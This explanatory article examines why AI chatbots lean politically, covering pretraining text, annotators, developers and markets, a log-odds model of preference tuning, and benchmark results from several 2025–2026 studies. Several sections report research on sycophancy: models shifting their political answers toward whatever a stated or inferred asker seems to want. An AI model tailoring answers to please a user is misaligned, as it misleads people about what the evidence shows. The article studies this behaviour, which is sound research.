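# Why language models lean politically: training data, annotators, developers and markets

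## What political lean means and where in training it can enter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which are programs that write text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. A model has a political lean if its answers regularly fall on one side of party or left-right divisions. In standard tests, most chatbots answer political questions to the left of the average voter, though a few, notably Grok, do not. Finding the source of a lean is harder than measuring the lean, because many people shape a chatbot before the public can use it. Some wrote the text it learned from, others rated its answers, and a company with competitors wrote rules for it.

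### A pattern in the answers

The definition covers only behaviour. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the way political scientists place senators on a scale by their roll-call votes, or judges by their rulings, without making claims about their beliefs. This caution matters more with a model, which lacks the party, the reputation and the discomfort at self-contradiction that give a senator's positions some consistency. A model's answers change with the wording of the prompt and the role that the prompt assigns. When the same researchers reworded their survey prompt, the new answers matched the old ones with a kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is consistent enough to call a tendency, but it is still the tendency of a model under a particular prompt. A model's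 lean can also differ by topic, as when Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing.

Most of the research on this subject speaks of "political bias", a term that political scientists avoid. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, and in politics nobody agrees on what should stand in for the truth. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no neutral point exists. Between left and right lie moderate views, which are a political position too. Silence doesn't escape the problem, since taking no side favours whichever side is already stronger. A chatbot that refuses political questions may look neutral one answer at a time and still be lopsided overall, if it refuses more often on one side. (Fisher and colleagues keep the word "bias" all the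 same, and think developers can approximate neutrality.)

Researchers can study what moved a model politically by comparing two measurements on the same scale, even if they disagree about where the centre of that scale lies.

### How a chatbot gets made, and who makes the choices

Two accounts of the training process are unusually open. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data and intermediate versions of a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation.

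The first step is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from crawled web pages, academic PDFs and other sources. Millions of people supplied the opinions in that text, but the developer's staff chose the sources and filters and decided which documents to repeat because they seemed to be of good quality. Those choices could have a political effect even if the staff weren't thinking about politics.

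The result is the base model, which can already have been trained on assistant-like text. Olmo 3's developers finished their base model on a further 100 billion tokens. About 6% of these were instructions with answers, and roughly another 6% were quiz questions that an OpenAI model had written from Reddit threads. This training came before the official start of post-training, the stage that turns the base model into an assistant.

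Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the examples by hand, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. Olmo 3's chat version used more than two million prompts, and many of the answers came from other models, including GPT-4.1. The developer's main choice here is which model to copy, and that choice can affect the new model's politics. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a "teacher" model's political preferences passed to its "students" even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. The Olmo 3 team also made one openly political choice, filtering out examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values".

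Preference training comes next and makes preferred answers more likely. In OpenAI's 2022 version, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A separate reward model learned to predict those rankings by scoring answers, and OpenAI then trained the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a shortcut of the same name (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

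OpenAI's researchers described whose preferences shaped their model. The annotators who compared answers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the annotators' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and they were admitted from a waitlist that began with the company's own employees. For Olmo 3, no human compared the answers. In a large share of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a big Chinese model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. A GPT model judged other pairs. If Olmo 3 leans politically, its own annotators can't be the reason, though the annotators behind Qwen or GPT might be.

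Many developers also write behaviour rules, which state how the model should answer. These rules affect the model's answers only when they are used as instructions to annotators, as a prompt for a model that writes or grades answers, or as part of the system prompt. The system prompt is text that the developer, or another company building on the model, places before the user's message each time the model runs. It does not change the trained model, so its author can revise it quickly. Fisher and colleagues mention that Anthropic uses such prompts to steer models away from subjective political questions.

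Last, many chatbots search the web before they answer. The search company's ranking then determines which pages the model receives, and the developer chooses the search service. Olmo 3 learned to search from examples that used Google results, supplied through an outside service. A chatbot with search on may therefore give a different political answer than the same model gives when tested without search.

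### Four candidate causes, and a comparison for each

The candidates are the text, the annotators, the developer and the market. Each predicts a difference between two models that are otherwise alike.

If pretraining text causes the lean, models pretrained on different text should lean differently after identical post-training. Hardly anyone can afford to run that experiment at full scale; at $2 per chip-hour, one training run of the larger Olmo 3 model would cost about $2.75 million. Researchers mostly use two substitutes. The first is to measure the correlation between the stances in training data and the stances that models express. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 across policy issues. The text explanation predicts this result, but it would also appear if post-training data had the same slant, and the paper reports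 that post-training data is even more lopsided. The second substitute is to give the same questions to a base model and to the chat model made from it. A lean that is already in the base model came from pretraining. Aldahoul and colleagues ran this test on three model families and attributed most of the lean to post-training. The test is cheap and informative, but it doesn't separate the effects of the different steps after pretraining.

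Isolating the annotators' influence requires keeping the base model, prompts and training method fixed and changing only whose opinions go in. Liu and colleagues came close to this. They took 200 survey questions on which the majorities of Democrats and Republicans gave different answers, and built eleven training sets in which one party's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They then trained the same three base models on each set. On questions that the training covered, the party with more of the examples got an even larger share of the model's answers. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of this excess. In one series of Llama models, agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the mix. So opinions in post-training data can push the same base model almost all the way to either side. The experiment doesn't show whether real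 annotators have had this effect, because it used survey majorities in place of paid raters and far more political material than ordinary training data contains.

Testing the developer's influence requires comparing versions of a model that differ only in their rules, either with and without the system prompt or before and after a revision of the behaviour rules. Outsiders can make the first comparison whenever the developer offers access without the system prompt. The second rarely isolates the effect of the rules, because a new version of a model tends to bring new data too. Evidence about the politics of a company's staff is weaker than either comparison, because it shows that staff had an opportunity to influence the model but not whether they used it.

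The market explanation is counter-positioning, in which a company gives its product a political character chosen to differ from its rivals'. To test this, researchers can compare a developer's models before and after it adopts such a strategy, and track rivals' models over the same months in case all models were drifting. The company's statements about its intentions also help, because an owner's convictions could produce the same shift in answers without any commercial motive.

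More than one of these four explanations can be true of the same model, because some act through others. A wish to win customers cannot change an answer by itself. Someone has to filter the data, pick different example answers, instruct the annotators or edit the system prompt. The market can therefore be the motive for a change and the system prompt the means. Annotators and developers also overlap, because the developer hires the annotators and writes their instructions. The developer controls the selection of data, the guidelines, and the choice and pay of annotators, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) list in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* as the points where unintended bias can get into a reward model.

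### Adding up the contributions

Preference training has a simple formula behind it, which gives a way to put these contributions on one scale. Training with a reward model balances two aims: raise the reward, and stay close to the starting model. Without the second aim, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best solution would put all the probability on whichever single answer scored highest. With it, the ideal result for a given question is

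tuned(y) = base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here base(y) is the probability of answer y before tuning, tuned(y) is its probability afterwards, and r(y) is its reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. β is the strength of the tuning, so a larger β means a given reward can move the model further from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) write the formula this way in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the inverse, so in their work a large β means weak tuning.

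*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the proof in a few lines. It takes the expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the base model, differentiates with respect to the probability of each answer, and sets the result to zero. This gives ln tuned(y) = ln base(y) + β × r(y) + a constant, where the constant is the same for every answer. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

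Now take two answers to one political question, A on the left and B on the right, and divide the formula for A by the formula for B. Z cancels. Taking logarithms gives

ln [tuned(A) / tuned(B)] = ln [base(A) / base(B)] + β × [r(A) − r(B)]

The log-odds of two answers is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, and it is zero when both answers are equally likely. Tuning adds β times the difference in reward to the log-odds.

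Suppose a base model picks A over B by 55 to 45, so its log-odds of picking A are ln(55/45), or 0.20. If the chat model made from it picks A by 90 to 10, its log-odds are 2.20, so post-training added 2.00.

The same push would look uneven in percentages. The same 2.00 moves a model from 55% to 90%, a gain of 35 points, but moves a model that starts at 90% only to about 98.5%. It moves a base model that leans slightly the other way, at 45%, to about 86%, so a push this strong nearly erases a mild difference between base models. A base model that starts at 20% would still reach only 65%.

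The formula also shows how a mild preference among annotators could become a strong lean. In the InstructGPT set-up, the difference in reward represents the log-odds that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. If β is 1, a push of 2.00 requires annotators to prefer A about 88% of the time. If β is 4, 62% is enough. If annotators are indifferent, the second term is zero and the starting lean does not change. Preference data may often come close to this case. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets took nearly the same political positions, and that training on them did little to change the stances set during SFT.

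That finding is a reason not to attribute the whole 2.00 to annotators. Christian and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, the difference between any two models can be written as if a reward had produced it. This is only a way of describing the difference, and it works even when no reward model was involved. In practice, preference training starts from the SFT model, so comparing the raw base model with the finished chat model also captures the effect of SFT. If the model in the example stood at 80 to 20 after SFT, then SFT added 1.19 and later training added 0.81. Splitting the total requires the intermediate versions, which few developers publish. *Represented but misread* (2026) could follow the change step by step in only three of its six base models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus). Real training also only approximates the ideal solution.

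Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's team removed the final layer of the model that SFT had produced and trained the rest to output a score. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit some of the values of the language models they are built from. Pretraining text can therefore affect a chat model's lean through both the base model's log-odds and the reward difference r(A) − r(B). Subtracting the base model's lean from the chat model's removes only the first effect.

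## How far current models lean, and what the tests measure

To work out how much each cause contributes to a model's political lean, researchers must first measure the lean, and measurements of the same model can differ a lot. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on scales that political scientists had built for people. They had each model vote on 1,221 bills as if it were a member of the House of Representatives, rule on 1,749 cases as if it were a Supreme Court justice, and answer 46 policy questions as if it were a voter in the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They then placed models and humans on the same scales, based on which of them tended to give the same answers.

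### Moderate legislators, liberal voters

Compared with legislators, the models look moderate on the main dimension, which separates the two parties almost perfectly. They are spread across nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. On another dimension, which political scientists usually connect with civil rights, most models are more liberal than the median Democrat. Compared with Supreme Court justices, every model is to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, but most agree with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates.

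When placed among voters, the same models all fell on the Democratic side, and several, including GPT-4o, were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Even the most conservative models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

Part of the difference comes from whom the models are compared with. Few members of Congress fall between the parties, so a model can count as moderate just by siding with Democrats on some bills and Republicans on others. Many Supreme Court cases end unanimously or nearly so, which makes it easy to agree with both liberal and conservative justices. Many voters are in the middle, so a model that answers like a committed Democrat stands out against them.

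The change in comparison group can't fully explain the results, though, because it would leave the models in the same order, and their order changed. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was one of the most conservative models as a legislator and one of the most liberal as a voter. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. So the same model behaved differently depending on the bills, survey questions and assigned roles. Some of the spread is probably noise. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the most liberal "legislators", was also the only model whose answers changed a lot when the researchers shuffled the options.

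A single score also averages over topics. On the survey questions, roughly half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The tilt was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. A cause that shifted answers equally on every topic would not produce this pattern.

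### How far models differ from one another

The main chatbots leaned to different degrees in a June 2026 test by The Washington Post, although large developers all pretrain on a great deal of crawled web text. The Post asked the chatbots political questions and checked whether the answers argued one side or both. ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time, according to *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026). Google's Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides, according to *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Business Today, 2026).

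The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds results for three more models. Claude Opus 4.8 argued only the left's side in 43% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab advertises as conservative, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

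The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their outputs. That could explain why Grok and Arya lean left despite their marketing. It can't explain the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, which presumably comes from different choices by OpenAI and Google.

A much larger test produced almost the opposite result for ChatGPT. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) requested 148,302 pieces of Swedish writing from six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from online voter guides, with 77 tasks such as speeches, letters and social media captions. Each request had neutral, positive and negative versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". The researchers have not yet finished checking its ratings against human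 coders. On the neutral requests, the model behind ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text for 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so for nine, and wrote mostly one-sided text in favour of 50.

Writing in favour of a proposal does not by itself show a political lean, because some proposals come from the left and others from the right. The researchers therefore scored each model from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour) on every proposal and correlated the models' scores. Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other models, even though they come from the United States, China and France. Grok's average was 0.63, and its largest differences from the other models were to the right. For example, Grok scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

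Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, while the other five models averaged +0.83 and +0.79. A model that supported whatever the prompt proposed would have scored high on both. Comparing the two is useful because the "neutral" requests weren't quite neutral; the paper's example is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The other models' average of +0.63 on imprisoning children probably reflects the wording of the request more than a position on criminal justice.

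The comparison with parties is weaker evidence. All six models came out nearest to the Social Democrats, with Grok in a virtual tie between them and the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences in distance was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a finding of centrism, but the measure makes that result likely. The voter guides coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text about everything would score 0 throughout and be nearest to whichever party had the mildest positions. The study shows how models differ from each other better than it shows where they stand politically.

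*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), a role-play test, has a similar problem with its zero point. It took eight models through 20 scenarios, including a minimum wage dispute and a city that becomes a sanctuary for migrants. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three language models graded the replies on ten traits, five counted as left and five as right, for a total between −100 (right) and +100 (left). Seven of the eight models scored between 19 and 39. Only Grok scored on the right, though the paper gives its score as −22.7, −17.8 and −7.8 in different places, and the last is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

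Khetan and Khetan also gave the graders a balanced reply, which scored +15.5. Measured from that score, the seven models lean left by only about 4 to 23 points. A possible reason is that the list of traits counts "nuanced pragmatism" as left and "moral certainty" as right, so a model scores further left when it hedges. The published weights imply that these two traits produce nearly a third of the 45-point gap between Claude and Grok. More than half of the remaining gap comes from egalitarianism and openness to difference, which are closer to what most people mean by left and right.

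The most consistent result is that Grok was to the right of its rivals. This held in the Post's test, in Swedish, in the role play and, on average, in the scaling by Aldahoul and colleagues. Researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* and concluded that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. ChatGPT's results varied more. It was heavily one-sided in one test of written answers and the most balanced model in another.

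### The same question from a different person

All of these tests leave the model to guess who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) examines whether that guess affects the score. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to want. If a model assumes the questioner is liberal, a standard test would measure some of that shift along with the model's own lean.

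One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026, without a system prompt. It used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 items from the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz, and 1,556 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans. The models first answered every question with no introduction, giving 9,858 responses. They then answered 587 of the questions under six conditions, giving another 21,132 responses, for a total of 30,990. The main conditions differed only in what came before the question, which was either nothing or a single sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

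For the survey questions, the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of real respondents. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the model's answers into those of Democrats or Republicans. A model counts as closer to Democrats on a question if its distance to Democrats' answers is smaller than its distance to Republicans' answers.

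When given no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three tests. The Political Compass result is stronger than it looks, because agreeing counts as a right-leaning answer on 36 of its statements and a left-leaning answer on only 20. A tendency to agree with everything would therefore move a model's score to the right.

The conservative introduction reversed the result, leaving all six models closer to Republicans on most of the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties. The share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. On the Political Compass, which was scored from −2 to 2, five of the six models also crossed to the right of centre, while GPT-4o moved from −1.12 to −0.50 but stayed on the left. Measured by distance, models moved 0.081 towards Republicans after the conservative introduction, about eight times the 0.010 they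 moved towards Democrats after the progressive one.

For the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers also had the models state, before answering, which option the asker wanted to hear.

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats (range over six models) | Replies naming the Democrats' preferred option as what the asker wants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
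| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The two columns move together. Models answer an asker who states no identity almost as they answer a progressive, and their predictions of what would please the two are also similar. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard test partly measures how models adapt their answers to an imagined questioner who is presumed to expect a left-leaning answer. They don't claim that the lean is only an artefact.

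### Could it be a ceiling?

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require an imagined liberal, is that a model has much more room to move right than left if it already answers like a Democrat on three-quarters of the questions.

Törnberg and Schimmel discuss this possibility, but their main statistical argument doesn't rule it out. Across the six models, those that leaned further left by default moved further right for a conservative user (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for a progressive one (−0.79). This counts against the idea that training has made models resist conservative users. But Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a ceiling would produce both correlations too. Each shift is also measured from the model's default position, so some correlation is built into the calculation.

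Their supplementary figures suggest a limit to how close the models can get to Democrats' answers. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models' average distance from Democrats ranged from 0.17 to 0.31 with no introduction. With the progressive introduction, all six were between 0.17 and 0.22. Gemini, which started furthest away, moved 0.09 closer, while GPT-5 started at 0.17 and didn't get any closer. The distance can't fall to zero because a model usually picks one option where Democrats as a group spread over several. These models were probably near the lowest value they could reach.

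The eightfold ratio is unstable for a related reason. Its denominator, the mean change in distance from Democrats under the progressive introduction, is so close to zero that the ratio can take almost any value. That change was −0.010 in the original run and 0.000 when the researchers averaged four runs. The difference between the two introductions' effects was much steadier, at 0.15 to 0.16 in every version.

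Log-odds can correct for this roughly, since they stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, a model starts at 73.5%. The progressive introduction moves it to 89%, which adds 1.07 to the log-odds, and the conservative one moves it to 28.5%, which subtracts 1.94. On this scale the conservative introduction is a little less than twice as strong. The correction is only rough because a share of questions isn't the probability of an answer and the midpoints stand in for individual models. Even so, it suggests that a ceiling accounts for much of the asymmetry, though perhaps not all.

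The remaining evidence is the models' guesses about what the asker wants, but a model with no information about the asker may just name the answer it is about to give. When the researchers instead had models describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. But the models rated this person's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint.

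Another test in the same paper makes it harder to argue that models lean left mainly to please an asker they assume is a liberal academic. If they did, they should have given noticeably more conservative answers when the researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey. Instead, the default lean barely changed for askers with no obvious politics. The average distance from Democrats rose by 0.035 for the ordinary American and 0.032 for a retiree, and fell by 0.008 for a student with civics homework. It rose by 0.469 for the conservative Republican.

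The experiment shows that a stated party identity can overturn a model's answers. Some of that may be obedience, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can also be read as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. But the researchers saw a weaker version of the same pattern when the asker claimed to work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which is much harder to mistake for an instruction.

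Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found similar adaptation with a different design. They gave models a short biography of the user before asking survey questions about ten contentious topics. The user's stated ideology moved answers in both directions, and the answers given to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

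The same researchers also varied the terms and assumptions in the questions, and found the opposite asymmetry. Wording that favoured the side models took for liberal users moved answers by 0.74 points, while the opposite wording moved them by only 0.23. This shows that models don't always shift further to the right than to the left, but it doesn't directly contradict Törnberg and Schimmel, because changing a question is different from changing who asks it.

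### Forced choices and free text

Suppose a model slightly prefers the left-wing answer, 55 to 45, on each of 40 questions. A forced-choice test that always records the most likely answer will record a left-wing answer on all 40. If the test instead draws answers at random according to their probabilities, it will record 22 left-wing answers on average. The model might present both sides every time if asked to discuss the same issues in its own words. All three results describe the same model correctly. Aldahoul and colleagues used settings close to the first procedure, so their scores are more reliable evidence of which way models lean than of how strongly they lean.

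*The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports such a reversal. A chat model was given 84 unfinished sentences on political subjects, and it continued every one with neutral text that included several perspectives. The paper argues that earlier tests found a left lean because they didn't allow balanced answers. If so, a model forced to choose may happen to give answers coded as progressive without having any preference that would appear in ordinary use.

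The lean does not seem to be limited to questionnaires. In the Post's test, ChatGPT could have given both sides but mostly didn't. A model that writes balanced prose can also show a preference when asked to choose, and people do ask chatbots which policy is better.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the formats more systematically by asking the same models their reworded questions in both multiple-choice and open form. For seven models with public weights, the two scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. Testing a model on one topic in only one format therefore carries a considerable risk of placing the model on the wrong side.

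Wording adds to that risk. Swapping one contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", changed which side these seven models supported in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for three closed models. Not all newer models are more consistent. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1%.

Tests can disagree even when they all require a choice. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire of 75 policy questions and also had models vote on real Swiss referendums. Earlier questionnaire studies had placed models left of centre, but on the referendums the models agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Those two would look right-wing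 on a test made up mostly of progressive proposals, even though they were only rejecting change.

A score near the centre is also ambiguous, because a model can get one by guessing. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the Political Compass Test on eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages and with 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre. Its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model.

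They also told models to answer as centrists. This mostly made the largest Gemma model's answers milder and left their direction largely unchanged. On economic statements, its share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

These results matter for any study of what causes the lean, because training can change how a model responds to a test as well as which side it favours. Suppose a developer trains a model to present both sides of political questions, and its essays become balanced while its forced-choice answers stay the same. A researcher who measured only the essays would conclude that the training removed the lean, while one who used only a forced-choice questionnaire would conclude that it had no effect.

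A score near the centre can mislead too, because a model whose answers barely depend on the questions will also score there. Training that makes its answers consistent can then move the score left, either by revealing a lean the model already had or by creating one. This ambiguity affects comparisons between base models and chat models, including the one in which Aldahoul and colleagues attributed most of the lean to post-training. Preference training could also make a model more likely to agree with its user, which would change its score whenever the prompt hints at the user's politics. An explanation of a test score may therefore explain only how the model responds to the test. A causal claim is better supported when the effect appears in written answers as well as forced choices, and with different kinds of users.

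## Political content of the training text

Meta has blamed the leftward lean of language models on the text on the internet, and many researchers suspect the same. A model that learns to predict what people write could learn their politics too. To test this idea, researchers have counted the political documents in open training sets, and a few have changed the text that a model learns from and measured the result.

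### How a text predictor could pick up a lean

Knowing a speaker's party makes the next words of a political speech easier to predict. Someone who calls the estate tax a "death tax" probably wants to abolish it. Pretraining rewards a model for using clues like this. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used text from Congress to look for a partisan pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. A single direction in one layer distinguished a random Republican text from a random Democratic one about 94.5% of the time. Removing or amplifying the component along this direction while the model was writing shifted what it wrote. Tam studied a finished chat model, so the result doesn't show when in training the pattern arose.

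A typical test question gives no clue about who is answering. The model then has to spread its probability over the kinds of people who might be:

P(left answer) = Σ P(writer) × P(left answer | writer)

The sum is over kinds of writer, and P(writer) is the probability, given only the question, that this kind of person wrote the answer. Suppose every writer is a partisan who always gives their own side's answer, and the left has written 1.77 times as much of the relevant text as the right. The model will then give the left-wing answer with probability 1.77/2.77, or 64% (a log-odds of 0.57), even if nobody intended it to. Opening the prompt with "As a conservative Republican" changes P(writer), which may partly explain why Törnberg and Schimmel could reverse models' answers with one sentence.

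### What a count of documents leaves out

The probabilities in that formula depend on text that resembles the question, and counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents measures them only crudely. Such a count gives a short comment the same weight as a book, although the book contains far more words for the model to predict.

Repeated documents can also distort a count. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state media (outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences) from FineWeb, a widely used open collection of web pages. FineWeb's makers had removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Removing duplicates between crawls as well would have left 58 million articles. Some developers, including Olmo 3's, also repeat documents on purpose.

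The mix of text also depends on which publishers allow crawling. In FineWeb's English crawls, the share of state media pages from outlets under editorial control, as opposed to independent ones such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, which began in late 2024, to publishers opting out of crawling. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. The figures depend on how one classifies the outlets, and labels from 2022 give a rise from 33% to 82%. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so they can't explain much about how chatbots answer questions on American domestic politics. But the case shows that the political mix of a crawl can change quickly even if people keep writing the same things.

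Averages over a whole collection also hide differences between subjects. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open collection, for documents that overlapped heavily with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64% of all documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. The higher figure is more relevant to questions about those leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a count based on publishers would have missed most of them.

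### Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, provides the broadest count of left- and right-leaning text. They chose three models whose pretraining data doesn't overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (from a research institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (a 2023 model built for research). They drew uniform random samples of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining set and 200,000 from most of the other sets, excluding code and mathematics, and then removed non-English text. They used all of Olmo 3's DPO set, which is smaller.

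Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left, right or neutral. A left or right label overrode a neutral one. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's label was used. "Neutral" covered both centrist and non-political text.

| Training set | Where developers used it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
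| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT set | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO set | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. On 2,923 human-labelled news articles, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from Olmo's pretraining data, it found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. This suggests that the true left-to-right ratios are higher. Correcting for missed documents alone would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 1.9 using the rates from the Olmo documents, or to about 2.25 using the rates from the news articles.

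Wrongly marking neutral documents as political could have the opposite effect. The classifier's instructions listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although it is the tax's ordinary legal name. In the news test, the classifier assigned a side to 14% of the neutral articles. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to classify, but about 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral, so even a small error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly marked 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning, they would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. The test on Olmo's own data can't rule this out, because none of the 145 documents was neutral.

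Ceron and colleagues also checked the result against the news sites the documents came from. Of the documents from sites they could place on one side, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning sites. However, their list of the most-visited American news sites had 74 on the left and 20 on the right, so left-leaning sites already made up 79% of the list. The check therefore reflects which news sites are popular more than how developers selected their text.

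The post-training sets are the most lopsided, but only about 2.5% of their documents are political, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining sets. Some of the imbalance in the SFT set may have little to do with policy. Two of the topics the researchers found in its political documents have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respectful", which look like words from replies to offensive requests.

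The DPO ratio is even harder to interpret. If the preferred and rejected answers in a pair lean left to the same degree, the pair adds two left-leaning texts to the count without shifting the model's politics left or right.

### A correlation across eight issues

Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in the training text with those of the models on eight kinds of policy, including a larger welfare state, free markets, stricter migration rules, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini labelled documents as supporting or opposing each policy. A training set's score on an issue was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two.

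The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each statement came in 72 versions with different wordings and instructions, and each model answered every version 30 times, or 2,160 answers per model for each statement.

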